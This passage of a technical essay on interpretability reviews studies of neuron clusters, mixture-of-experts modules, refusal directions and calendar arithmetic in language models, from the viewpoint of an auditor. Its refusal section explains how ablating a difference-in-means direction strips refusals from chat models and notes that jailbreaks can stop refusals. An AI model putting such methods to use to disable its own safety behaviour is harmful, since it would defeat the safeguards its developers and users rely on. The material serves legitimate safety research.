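Several of the same researchers tested function directly in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021). They divided networks into 16 clusters, or 32 for ImageNet models, and split each cluster into pieces by layer. They cut all the weights into and out of one piece, recorded the drop in accuracy, and did the same to 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

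They built a second kind of graph, in which the edge between two neurons is the squared rank correlation of their activations across a set of images. An auditor who has activation logs but not the model's weights could build this graph.

Two measures summarise the results. The Fisher statistic combines how high each cluster ranks among its 19 random groups. It is about 0.98 if the clusters are no different from random groups, and higher if unusually many rank near the top. The effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from removing a cluster and μ is the mean damage from removing its random groups. It is above 1 if removing a cluster typically does more damage than removing a random group.

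| Network | Weight graph: Fisher statistic | Weight graph: effect | Activation graph: Fisher statistic | Activation graph: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.46 | 0.88 |
| CNN, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.73 | 1.08 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.89 | 1.13 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.98 |

In VGG-16, an effect of 1.21 corresponds to about one and a half times the damage of removing a random group. In the CIFAR-10 network, 0.68 corresponds to about half the damage. The Fisher statistic is still high there because a few clusters matter a great deal, even though the typical one matters less than a random group. An auditor could use the clustering to list groups to test, but couldn't assume that any particular group on the list is important.

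Hod and colleagues found no clear difference on the Fisher statistic between graphs built from weights and graphs built from recorded activations, so in these networks the weights alone were about as useful for screening.

Hod and colleagues had much less success in showing what the clusters do. If a cluster handled one class of image, such as dogs, removing it should reduce accuracy on that class far more than on the others. But in every network they tested this way, the gap between the most and least affected classes was smaller, on average, for clusters than for random groups. They also searched for images that strongly activate a whole cluster. This worked better for clusters than for random groups in most networks, and especially well for activation clusters in the CIFAR-10 network (an effect of 1.33). That last result is close to circular, because the activation graph groups neurons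 that respond together. They acknowledge that their method does not identify a cluster's sub-task.

The removals support the claim that some clusters matter more than random groups do, but they don't show what any cluster does. They also don't quite show that a cluster matters *as a unit*, because a group of ten neurons in which only one matters would pass the same test. Ruling that out requires removing the members separately too.

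### Groups of neurons in language models

Both 2021 studies covered only image classifiers, and their weight graph does not apply directly to transformers. No single weight connects a neuron in one transformer layer to a neuron in the next, because both read from and write to the residual stream. Recent work mostly groups neurons by their estimated effect on the output instead.

The largest such search comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. They estimated the effect of removing each neuron by multiplying its activation by a gradient, the rate at which the log-probability of the model's top prediction changes with that activation. They then linked neurons that repeatedly appeared together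 among the five highest-scoring in their layers, and used a graph algorithm to find tightly linked groups.

Then they ablated the groups on new prompts. A group passed if removing it changed the next-token probabilities substantially and removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers instead changed them little. For 10.3% of prompts, some group of at most 128 neurons passed in at least one layer.

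In a smaller comparison of scoring methods, the gradient-based groups covered 9.94% of prompts. Groups chosen by activation size covered 2.72%, and groups chosen by activation size times the length of the neuron's output vector covered 2.74%. Shuffling members between the gradient-based groups gave 2.91%, which is a demanding baseline because the shuffled groups still contain neurons selected using the gradient. An auditor with only logged activations and output norms would have covered less than a third as many prompts as with the gradient. Computing the gradient requires running the model but not changing it.

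One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing all six shifted the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match.) Shilov and colleagues then kept the six and removed the other MLP neurons in those layers, except for four that rank among the most important in their layers on more than 20% of prompts. This shifted the predictions by a median of only 0.053. Removing any one of the six as well made almost no difference, because the other five compensated.

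That is good evidence that the group is a unit, and there is also evidence for its function. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed, 99.7% ended in "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", removing the group changed the top prediction from "essential" to "crucial". Other groups depend on one member. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

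*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) starts from functions instead of clusters. It uses 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, the researchers used gradients to estimate which 0.1% of neurons mattered most for each task. Replacing those neurons' activations with activations from an altered version of the problem cut accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same area and by 2.5% on tasks in other areas. These results support labeling the neurons by area, but the labels come from the researchers' choice of tasks and not from the shape of any cluster.

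### Groups of experts

Mixture-of-experts models have built-in groups of neurons. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The text that the router sends to an expert may not reliably indicate what the expert does.

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested that inference on Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. Before removing any experts, they used routing records to pick a family of the 16 experts most associated with each of six kinds of text: Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. A family counted as a module if removing it hurt performance on its own kind of text more than removing 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it hurt performance on any other kind.

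Removing five of the six families did more damage than removing random experts, but only the Arabic family passed every check. Removing it raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80 nats, against a threshold of 0.64 set by the random groups, and raised the loss on English by 0.43. The Spanish family passed the selectivity test by 0.002, then failed it by 0.015 in a rerun at full numerical precision. Removing the code family had no measurable effect on solving programming problems, although it made the model much worse at predicting the text of those problems. Routing records were therefore a fair guide to whether a family mattered, but they did not reliably show what it was for.

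Common statistics may not even show how important a single expert is. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested four of them in three smaller models, including how often the router uses an expert and the size of the expert's output. They removed the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked active expert at each of 200 token positions and compared the damage. No statistic reliably predicted the damage at any layer they tested, though their samples could have missed a weak effect. Redundancy explains part of the result, since removing seven of the eight active experts in the early and middle layers of a model called OLMoE raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average.

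One reason labels fail may be that an expert has no single subject. *RouterInterp* (2026) took the 20 SAE features that best predict when an expert is active and sorted them by meaning. The features covered many unrelated topics.

Geometry is a better substitute for interventions when the model's design makes it meaningful. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained a small model whose router picks experts by cosine similarity, so an expert's position partly determines when the model uses it. Blocking an expert associated with words about time lowered the probability of those words by 33.7% on relevant prompts, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Blocking the 100 experts in the surrounding cluster lowered it by 33.4%. The cluster would have passed a comparison with random groups of 100, even though one member accounted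 for the whole effect.

Developers can also train models to have usable groups. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) made all the tokens of a document draw on a shared pool of experts during training. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject then lowered accuracy by about 1 point, compared with about 10 in a standard model. An auditor who knows a model was trained this way has more reason to trust its groups, but the removal test is still worth running because it takes little compute compared with training.

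### Groups of decomposed parameters

Parameter decomposition tries to learn better units than the neurons and experts that the architecture supplies. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a 67-million-parameter language model into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They trained the pieces so that few are necessary on each input, and so that removing the others does little harm even when an adversary chooses which to remove. One mechanism may span several pieces, so they also introduced a way to cluster the pieces, though they seldom needed it.

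Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an undated research note on Goodfire's sharing site, compares grouping pieces that matter on the same inputs ("coactivation") with grouping them by the geometry of their gradients. On 20 small networks with known mechanisms, coactivation scored 0.992 at recovering the right groups, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A geometric measure, Fisher cosine, scored −0.012, and the best geometric alternative, K-FAC, scored 0.248.

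"Coactivation" here refers to each piece's causal importance, which the decomposition learned by ablating pieces during training. The better grouping therefore relied on interventions, so it doesn't show that recorded activations are better than geometry. Coactivation also did worse than Fisher cosine on 27 artificial decompositions where the importance scores carried no information, scoring about 0 compared with 0.36. The note is one person's work and has at least one error, since it calls the method "variational" where Bushnaq and colleagues call it "adversarial".

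Mayner also ran removal tests on the 67-million-parameter model. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", ablating the coactivation clusters selected for pronoun agreement lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2 nats, compared with less than 2 for clusters from either of two geometric methods. Restoring only the coactivation clusters recovered the prediction almost completely, while restoring only the geometric ones had almost no effect. But removing the coactivation clusters also disrupted unrelated text more. These clusters clearly matter for predicting "her", but some of the extra damage may come from disrupting other functions, so the test does not establish that pronoun agreement is their specific function.

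## Refusal directions: different angles with the same effect, right angles without independence

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests. A simple measurement on recorded activations can help locate a direction that controls this behaviour. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream h at the same layer and token position each time, and subtract one average from the other:

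d = average of h over harmful requests − average of h over harmless requests

Dividing d by its norm gives a unit vector r, the difference-in-means direction. The calculation needs no training and no change to the model, so an auditor with activation logs could do it. However, d reflects every average difference between the two sets. If the harmful requests are also shorter, d will partly represent request length.

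### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one difference-in-means direction that controlled refusal. Ablating it sharply lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

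The averages give a different d for each layer and each token position after the request, so a model with 32 layers and five such positions has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues chose that direction by ablating and adding the candidates on separate validation prompts and comparing the effects. An auditor limited to logs could compute all 160 but wouldn't know which one to report. The choice matters. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that ablating most of the candidates disturbed the answers to harmless requests too much in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family.

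Arditi and colleagues also warn that the meaning of their direction is unclear. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of changing it, but the direction might represent something that leads to refusal, such as harmfulness. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal. They took a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the tokens after it, and showed by intervention that the two work separately. Under some jailbreaks, the model stops refusing but still represents the request as harmful.

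In models that write out their reasoning before answering, the residual stream is only part of the refusal mechanism. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that the written reasoning partly counteracts steering unless the model can rewrite it while being steered.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal directions by gradient descent instead of by averaging. They adjusted a vector until ablating it and adding it changed refusal in the desired ways, with a penalty for changing the answers to harmless requests. Ablating the resulting directions lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, less than ablating the difference-in-means direction did, so the difference-in-means direction probably included something besides refusal.

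They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Each region contains every sum λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N in which b₁ to b_N are perpendicular unit vectors and no λ is negative. With two vectors this fills a quarter of a plane, and with more it fills a cone. They found "concept cones" of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, and tested 256 random directions from each cone. The weakest of these became much weaker as the number of dimensions grew, particularly in small models, so it is only roughly true that every direction in a cone works.

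The edges of a cone are at right angles to one another, and each affects refusal. An auditor therefore can't infer from a cosine of 0 between two candidate directions that they have different functions.

A cone of refusal directions can reflect a single mechanism. Suppose the later layers respond to only one direction c, and a direction r in the cone has a cosine of k with c. Steering by αr moves the stream by kα along c, so a larger α makes up for a smaller k. If c lies halfway between two perpendicular edges of the cone, k is 0.71 for both, and both will steer the model. But if the stream's refusal signal lies along c, ablating r removes only k² of it, which is half for either edge.

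Part of a steering vector may also have little or no effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added a random perpendicular vector to each of its steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. The average change in effect was about 0.2 standard deviations or less. If the original and added vectors both have length 1, their sum points 45 degrees away from the original, so a large angle between two steering vectors can come entirely from a component with little or no effect.

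Another weakness of the cones as evidence of separate mechanisms is that Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same target responses, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that the shared targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Perpendicular directions that change each other

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states the usual assumption about right angles: two features can vary independently only if their directions are perpendicular. It is tempting to assume the converse as well, that perpendicular directions *are* independent. At the point of intervention, this is correct. If r·v = 0, ablating v leaves the stream's component along r unchanged:

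r·(h − (h·v)v) = r·h − (h·v)(r·v) = r·h

But the next layer reads the altered stream. Suppose v is (1, 0), r is (0, 1) and the stream holds (2, 1). A neuron in the next layer reads along v and writes along r, so it adds (0, 2) and the stream becomes (2, 3). If we ablate v first, the stream holds (0, 1) and the neuron adds nothing. The ablation itself doesn't change the component along r, but after the next layer that component is 1 instead of 3.

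An auditor could find this link in the weights, because the neuron's input vector is parallel to v and its output vector is parallel to r. But in a real model, the influence can pass through many neurons and attention heads over dozens of layers, and the cosine between v and r contains no information about them.

To look for the effect in Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a refusal direction while keeping it perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They then ran 128 harmful requests through the model and tracked the cosine between the residual stream and each direction at every layer. Ablating either direction reduced the presence of the other in later layers.

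They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions r and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every one of those layers, ablating v leaves cos(h, r) unchanged and ablating r leaves cos(h, v) unchanged. The definition covers indirect effects because it compares the activations after the intervening layers have run. The cosine is a slightly imperfect measure because ablating v also shortens h, which by itself increases the size of cos(h, r). This increase is tiny when v accounts for little of h's length, and it is in the opposite direction from the drop they observed.

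By penalising changes in these cosines during the search, Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that are nearly independent in this sense and still affect refusal more than random vectors do. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the earlier ones. In Gemma 2 2B, refusal fell further with each direction added to the ablation, and ablating four together had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction. They take this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms. But a single direction that controls refusal and lies between them could produce the same gains, because each ablation would remove another part of it. Representational independence shows that neither direction changes how strongly the stream represents the other, but both may still feed the same component later in the model.

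A cosine also can't show which of two directions influences the other, because it is the same in either order. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that the persona a model adopts influences whether it refuses. At the steering layer, the cosine between the paper's persona and refusal directions is only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

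Models also refuse requests that are not harmful, for instance because a question is incomplete or asks for something the model can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of request, using 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones each time. One of the 11 kinds consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

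In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between the 11 directions range from −0.06 to 0.92 and are typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because recomputing a direction from other prompts of the same kind gave average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. Directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to directions for incomplete or unsupported requests.

Joad and colleagues then steered the model along each direction and measured how often it refused requests it should refuse (refusal) and harmless requests (over-refusal). They also removed each direction in turn (ablation) and measured how many refusals remained on the same 227 prompts, all of which Gemma normally refuses. The table gives results for seven of the directions.

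| Kind of request behind the direction | Cosine with the general safety direction | Refusal / over-refusal, steering strength 30 | Refusal / over-refusal, steering strength 60 | Refusals left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | 97% / 59% | 100% / 99% | 98% |
| Help with crime | 0.73 | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% | 86% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 98% / 65% | 100% / 100% | 99.6% |
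| Professional advice | 0.51 | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 91% / 38% | 95% / 69% | 97% |
| Treating the model as human | 0.23 | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% | 99.6% |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 100% |

At strength 100, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 98% of the requests it should refuse and at least 88% of the harmless ones. This agreement means little because any two directions look alike once the model refuses nearly everything, so the moderate strengths are more informative. Six of the 11 directions, three at strength 30 and three at 60, made Gemma refuse 65% to 71% of harmless requests and 95% to 100% of those it should refuse. The directions therefore differ in the strength they need, but they give nearly the same trade-off between correct refusals and over-refusals.

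The Gemma figures could hardly show a difference between directions, though, because refusal was already at least 89% at the lowest strength. A difference is easier to see in Llama-3-8B. At strength 1, the direction for help with crime gave 60% refusal and 31% over-refusal, while the direction for incomplete requests gave 46% refusal and 30% over-refusal. Each rate comes from only 100 prompts, but the gap suggests that some directions are more selective than others. Qwen-7B-Chat has a clear exception. Both rates start at 50% by design, and steering along the direction for incomplete requests left refusal at 50% and over-refusal at 47%.

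The moderate-strength figures are safer for comparing directions with one another than with the unsteered model, because they may come from a different set of prompts. Joad and colleagues state that the test set is designed so that every unsteered model scores 50% on both rates, but their strength-by-strength results for Llama start at 44% and 26%. In Gemma, the weakest push towards refusal gave over-refusal of only 20% to 29%.

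The angles do predict something about how a refusal is worded. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as human, all of its refusals cited its own limitations. When they steered it along the direction for inappropriate topics, all of its refusals cited safety or ethics. The split was less clean in Llama, and each figure comes from only 25 prompts.

### Why ablation gives a different answer

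If the 11 directions were interchangeable, ablating any one should have removed refusal about equally well. In Gemma, ablating any single direction left at least 86% of refusals in place. Some directions worked better in the other two models, but results varied widely.

A single control direction c would explain part of this. A direction with a cosine of 0.5 to c can steer the model if its strength is doubled, but ablating it removes only a quarter of the signal along c. That still doesn't explain why ablating the directions for hate speech and help with crime, which have a cosine of 0.92 with each other, leaves 99.6% and 86% of refusals, respectively. It also doesn't explain the difference between two directions that Joad and colleagues computed from WildGuardMix. They used the same formula and 64 prompts for each, but selected the prompts in different ways. Only ablation showed which direction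 mattered, since 98% of Gemma's refusals remained after ablating one and 24% after ablating the other.

Ablation also showed differences between kinds of refusal that had looked alike under steering. Ablating a safety direction that did work reduced Gemma's refusal rate to 0% on hate speech, help with crime and inappropriate topics. The rate remained between 34% and 45% on the four kinds of request that the model declines because they are incomplete, are unanswerable, are beyond its abilities or mistake it for a human. Those refusals must depend partly on something outside the safety direction.

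Ablating directions computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal removed more refusals than ablating most single-kind directions. Over five random draws, an average of 54% of refusals remained in Gemma, 62% in Llama and 65% in Qwen. The main results table shows a much larger effect for the mixed direction, but its figures match those the appendix gives for other selections of prompts. Even the smaller effect suggests that the kinds of refusal share a component.

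Joad and colleagues looked for that component with an SAE. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 SAE features that best separated refused requests from harmless ones. Any two lists shared at least 731 features at each of the three layers they examined. (They also report that about 880 features appear on all 11 lists, which is impossible if some pairs share fewer than 800.)

In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha built refusal vectors by three methods, including difference in means, and traced how each vector affects the model's output. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they searched for its circuit, the smallest set of connections that reproduces at least 85% of the steering effect. The circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and one vector's circuit largely reproduced the effect of another's. Random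 circuits twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect. The vectors differ mostly where they enter the model and then act through much the same connections, so an auditor would be wrong to infer three refusal mechanisms from the angles between them.

Two directions separated by a small angle can also have different functions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a model can represent two different features along almost the same direction and still read them separately. This result holds only if the vectors that write and read features can vary in length. If their lengths are all near 1, different features must be nearly perpendicular.

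### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Joad and colleagues compared requests on different subjects, so their angles could partly reflect the prompts, although each kind of request covered many topics. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled the wording more tightly by writing 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and format. In each set, one prompt asks about something that doesn't exist or that the model can't know, another asks for something private or harmful, and the other two are close variants that the model should answer. They used three models, plus copies they had trained further on both types of refusal.

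Subtracting the activations on the answerable variants gives one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. At the layer where the two agree most, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 across the six models. Son and colleagues then split each direction into a shared part, along the bisector of the two directions, and a remainder. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39, which they read as a large common mechanism with a smaller specific one. But these lengths are √((1 + k)/2) and √((1 − k)/2), where k is the cosine, so they add no evidence beyond it. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a "shared" part of length 0.71.

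Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the other way around, an asymmetry that a cosine can't show. A probe fitted to safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, about as accurate as on safety refusals. A probe fitted to knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would score 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. A misplaced threshold could also contribute, since a probe with a useful direction can still have the wrong threshold for a new set of prompts.

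Their steering results broadly agree with those of Joad and colleagues. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the answerable questions, with a strong effect in the retrained Llama and a weaker one in the retrained Gemma. In the example they print, adding only the remainder of the knowledge direction shifted the reason for refusing towards uncertainty, while adding only the remainder of the other direction shifted it towards safety.

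The comparison depends on the layer as well as the prompts. The two directions are most similar between a quarter and halfway through the network, whereas the component specific to knowledge refusals becomes visible only in the last few layers. On Gemma-2-9B, Son and colleagues report a cosine of 0.71 between knowledge and safety refusals, while Joad and colleagues report 0.30 between general safety refusals and requests beyond the model's abilities. Those categories are not identical, but each number also reflects a particular choice of prompts, layer and token position, so an auditor would be wrong to report either as the single angle between safety refusals and other refusals.

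## Circles for months and weekdays, and the arithmetic behind them

A single direction suits a concept that varies in strength, such as refusal, but it suits the months of the year less well because their order wraps around from December to January. On a circle, every month can sit next to both of its neighbours. Language models represent the months in order on one circle and the weekdays on another.

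A model could do calendar arithmetic by rotating round the circle of months, but Llama-3.1-8B, which researchers have studied closely on this point, uses a different method. To see how rotation would work, suppose each month lies 30 degrees further round than the one before, so that August, the eighth month, is at 240 degrees. Adding six months is a half turn, which leads to 420 degrees. That is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of February. A model that rotated like this would never have to compute 6 + 8 = 14. It was natural to expect large models to use rotation because small transformers trained only on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) do compute with circles.

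### Finding the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) first found the circles by measurement alone, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped SAE directions with high cosine similarity to one another, then looked at the part of each activation that a group accounts for. In GPT-2 Small, one group held the weekdays in a circle, another the months and a third the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, the word "winter" falls between December and January.

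Even unrelated features can be plotted against each other, so Engels and colleagues also defined when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of one-dimensional ones. Latitude and longitude don't qualify if they are independent. On a circle, the two coordinates constrain each other, since a point at the far right has to be halfway up. They scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on this property and a related one, and the circles for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

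GPT-2, however, can't use its circles for arithmetic. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it answered 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get. Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday and 125 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. An auditor who took the circles as evidence that a model can do calendar arithmetic would have been wrong about GPT-2.

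### Moving a day round its circle

In the two more capable models, Engels and colleagues intervened at the token that names the day or month. They fitted a probe that reads a position on the circle from the five directions in which the activations vary most. They then replaced that position with a different day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17 of 32, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

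They also moved the point off the circle, trying 100 angles and a range of distances from the centre, up to twice the circle's radius. At layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

Intervening on the plane found by clustering SAE directions worked nearly as well as using the fitted probe, so in this case static geometry could be used to find a place where interventions work. At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane put the intended answer ahead of the original one by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for the probe. At layer 6, the same plane still gave a lead of 2.32 logits, while the probe fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect there.

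Engels and colleagues used interventions to show that later layers read the day from the circle. They concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, but the results would look the same if those layers turned the day into an ordinary number and added to it. Even among small transformers that do compute on circles, researchers have described two algorithms, the "clock" and the "pizza", that use the same circular representations.

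### Where Llama combines the month and the interval

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) investigated which algorithm Llama-3.1-8B uses to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour time, and plain sums such as "6+8=".

Llama's outputs count against the idea that it adds months by rotating around a circle. Four months after January and four months after November are the same turn on a circle, so rotation gives no reason for one to be harder. But Llama's accuracy fell as the sum of the starting month's number (1 to 12) and the interval grew: 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums between 12 and 24, and 31% for higher sums. An auditor could have noticed this without access to the model's internals.

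To find where the model combines the month and the interval, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method looks for a small subspace of the residual stream whose contents can be swapped between prompts with a predictable effect. If h_o is the activation on the original prompt and h_c the activation on another prompt, the swap is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The subspace had at most 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and sums, out of 4,096. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts R until the swaps produce the predicted answers. Suppose the original prompt asks for two months after April and the other asks for six months after October. If the subspace holds the starting month, the swap should make the model answer "December", which is two months after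 October.

They searched separately for the starting point, the interval and the answer at every layer, always at the last token of the prompt. The table shows how often swaps at layer 18 had the predicted effect on prompt pairs kept out of the search.

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Interval, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
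| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The success rate for swapping the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points just after the MLP at layer 18. This MLP therefore seems to combine the starting point and the interval into something that determines the answer. A search this flexible can find a subspace that the model doesn't normally use, but separate searches for the four tasks all led to the same layer. Swapping whole activations, which involves no search, also located the answer there.

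If the model reached February by rotating around the circle of months, we would expect to find that circle where the model computes the answer. Feucht and colleagues repeated the circular probe of Engels and colleagues. At the month's token, they found the circle of starting months throughout the network. At the last token, the circle of answers did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer could already be swapped. This suggests that the model does not use rotation, but the evidence is fairly weak because the probe searched only the five directions of greatest variation and could have missed a smaller circle.

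### Fourteen, then February

Patching activations between calendar questions and plain sums gave much stronger evidence. If Llama answers "six months after August" by first computing 6 + 8 = 14, the activation at layer 18 should contain a representation of 14 that the model could also use in a plain sum. Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching in both directions, copying only the part of the activation that lies in the two tasks' answer subspaces.

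When Feucht and colleagues copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, they expected the model to answer "February", the month it should reach from 14. This worked about as often for months as the model answers such questions correctly by itself, and at least 40% of the time for every calendar task. When they copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to output 14. The prediction held for more than 60% of month questions, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. They suggest the extra 100 appears because calendar questions never require a hundreds digit. Copying into a sum never raised the probability of a month.

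One month after August and nine months after December are both September, but patching gave 9 for the first question and 21 for the second. On a circle of twelve months, 9 and 21 are the same point, so a model that only rotated around that circle couldn't have produced different numbers for the two questions.

Patching also helped explain the model's mistakes. On month questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patch still produced the correct total (here, 30) in 63% of interventions. The model had often added correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month.

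Circles take part in the addition, but their periods differ from those of the month and weekday circles. Probes fitted on plain sums showed that Llama represents a total by its position on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On a circle with period T, the number n lies at 360n/T degrees, so 14 lies at 144 degrees on the period-10 circle and 252 degrees on the period-20 circle, while 2 lies at 72 and 36 degrees. The same probes also detected these circles at layer 18 when the model was answering questions about months, weekdays and hours. An auditor who studied only the months' circle would have found a structure that the model uses, but would have picked the wrong circle for the addition.

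The account fits weekdays less neatly. Patching from weekday questions into sums gave totals four too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. When steering, Feucht and colleagues got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they don't understand how Llama numbers the weekdays.

### Twenty-eight shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that do the adding. For each neuron in the MLP at layer 18, they computed the share of its output vector's length that lies in the answer subspace for plain sums. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. Using the same measure, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. This is a static measurement of weights, but it depends on a subspace they found by intervening.

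They zeroed the 28 neurons, and in a separate test zeroed every other neuron in that MLP.

| Task | Unchanged model | 28 neurons zeroed | All others in the MLP zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months, intervals up to 12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays, intervals up to 7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours, intervals up to 24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |

The neurons clearly matter, and for months and weekdays they account for nearly all of this MLP's contribution. Accuracy without them stays well above chance, so the model must reach some answers in other ways.

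Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the stream. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading mainly for the starting hour and the other mainly for the interval. In one neuron, the first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the interval is one more than a multiple of five.

The geometry of the output vectors agrees well with the neurons' function. Each neuron's activation rises and falls with a regular period as the total increases, and its output vector points into the plane of the circle with the same period. Neurons with different periods have perpendicular output vectors. Clustering the 28 neurons by the cosines between their output vectors, ignoring sign, recovers the same groups as sorting them by when they activate. So someone who already knew which 28 neurons to look at could have sorted them from the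 weights alone.

Two neurons that track whether the total is odd or even push the residual stream in opposite directions, although their output vectors have a cosine of 0.997 within the answer subspace. This happens because one of them always has a negative activation, which reverses what it writes. An auditor working from the weights might miss this and take the neurons for duplicates. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed both, the model shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

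Steering with the circles themselves was harder. Feucht and colleagues took the probe directions from plain sums and used them to write a new total into calendar questions. Writing in 6, for example, should make the answer to any month question "June". This worked on average, but only after they multiplied the radius of each circle by 10. Results varied a lot between prompts. Steering mostly failed on "three months after January" but mostly succeeded on "seven months after January". Feucht and colleagues suggest that these features alone may not fully override what later layers compute. The patching results are better evidence for the addition, because patching used values that the model had produced itself and needed no amplification.

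### Representation and algorithm

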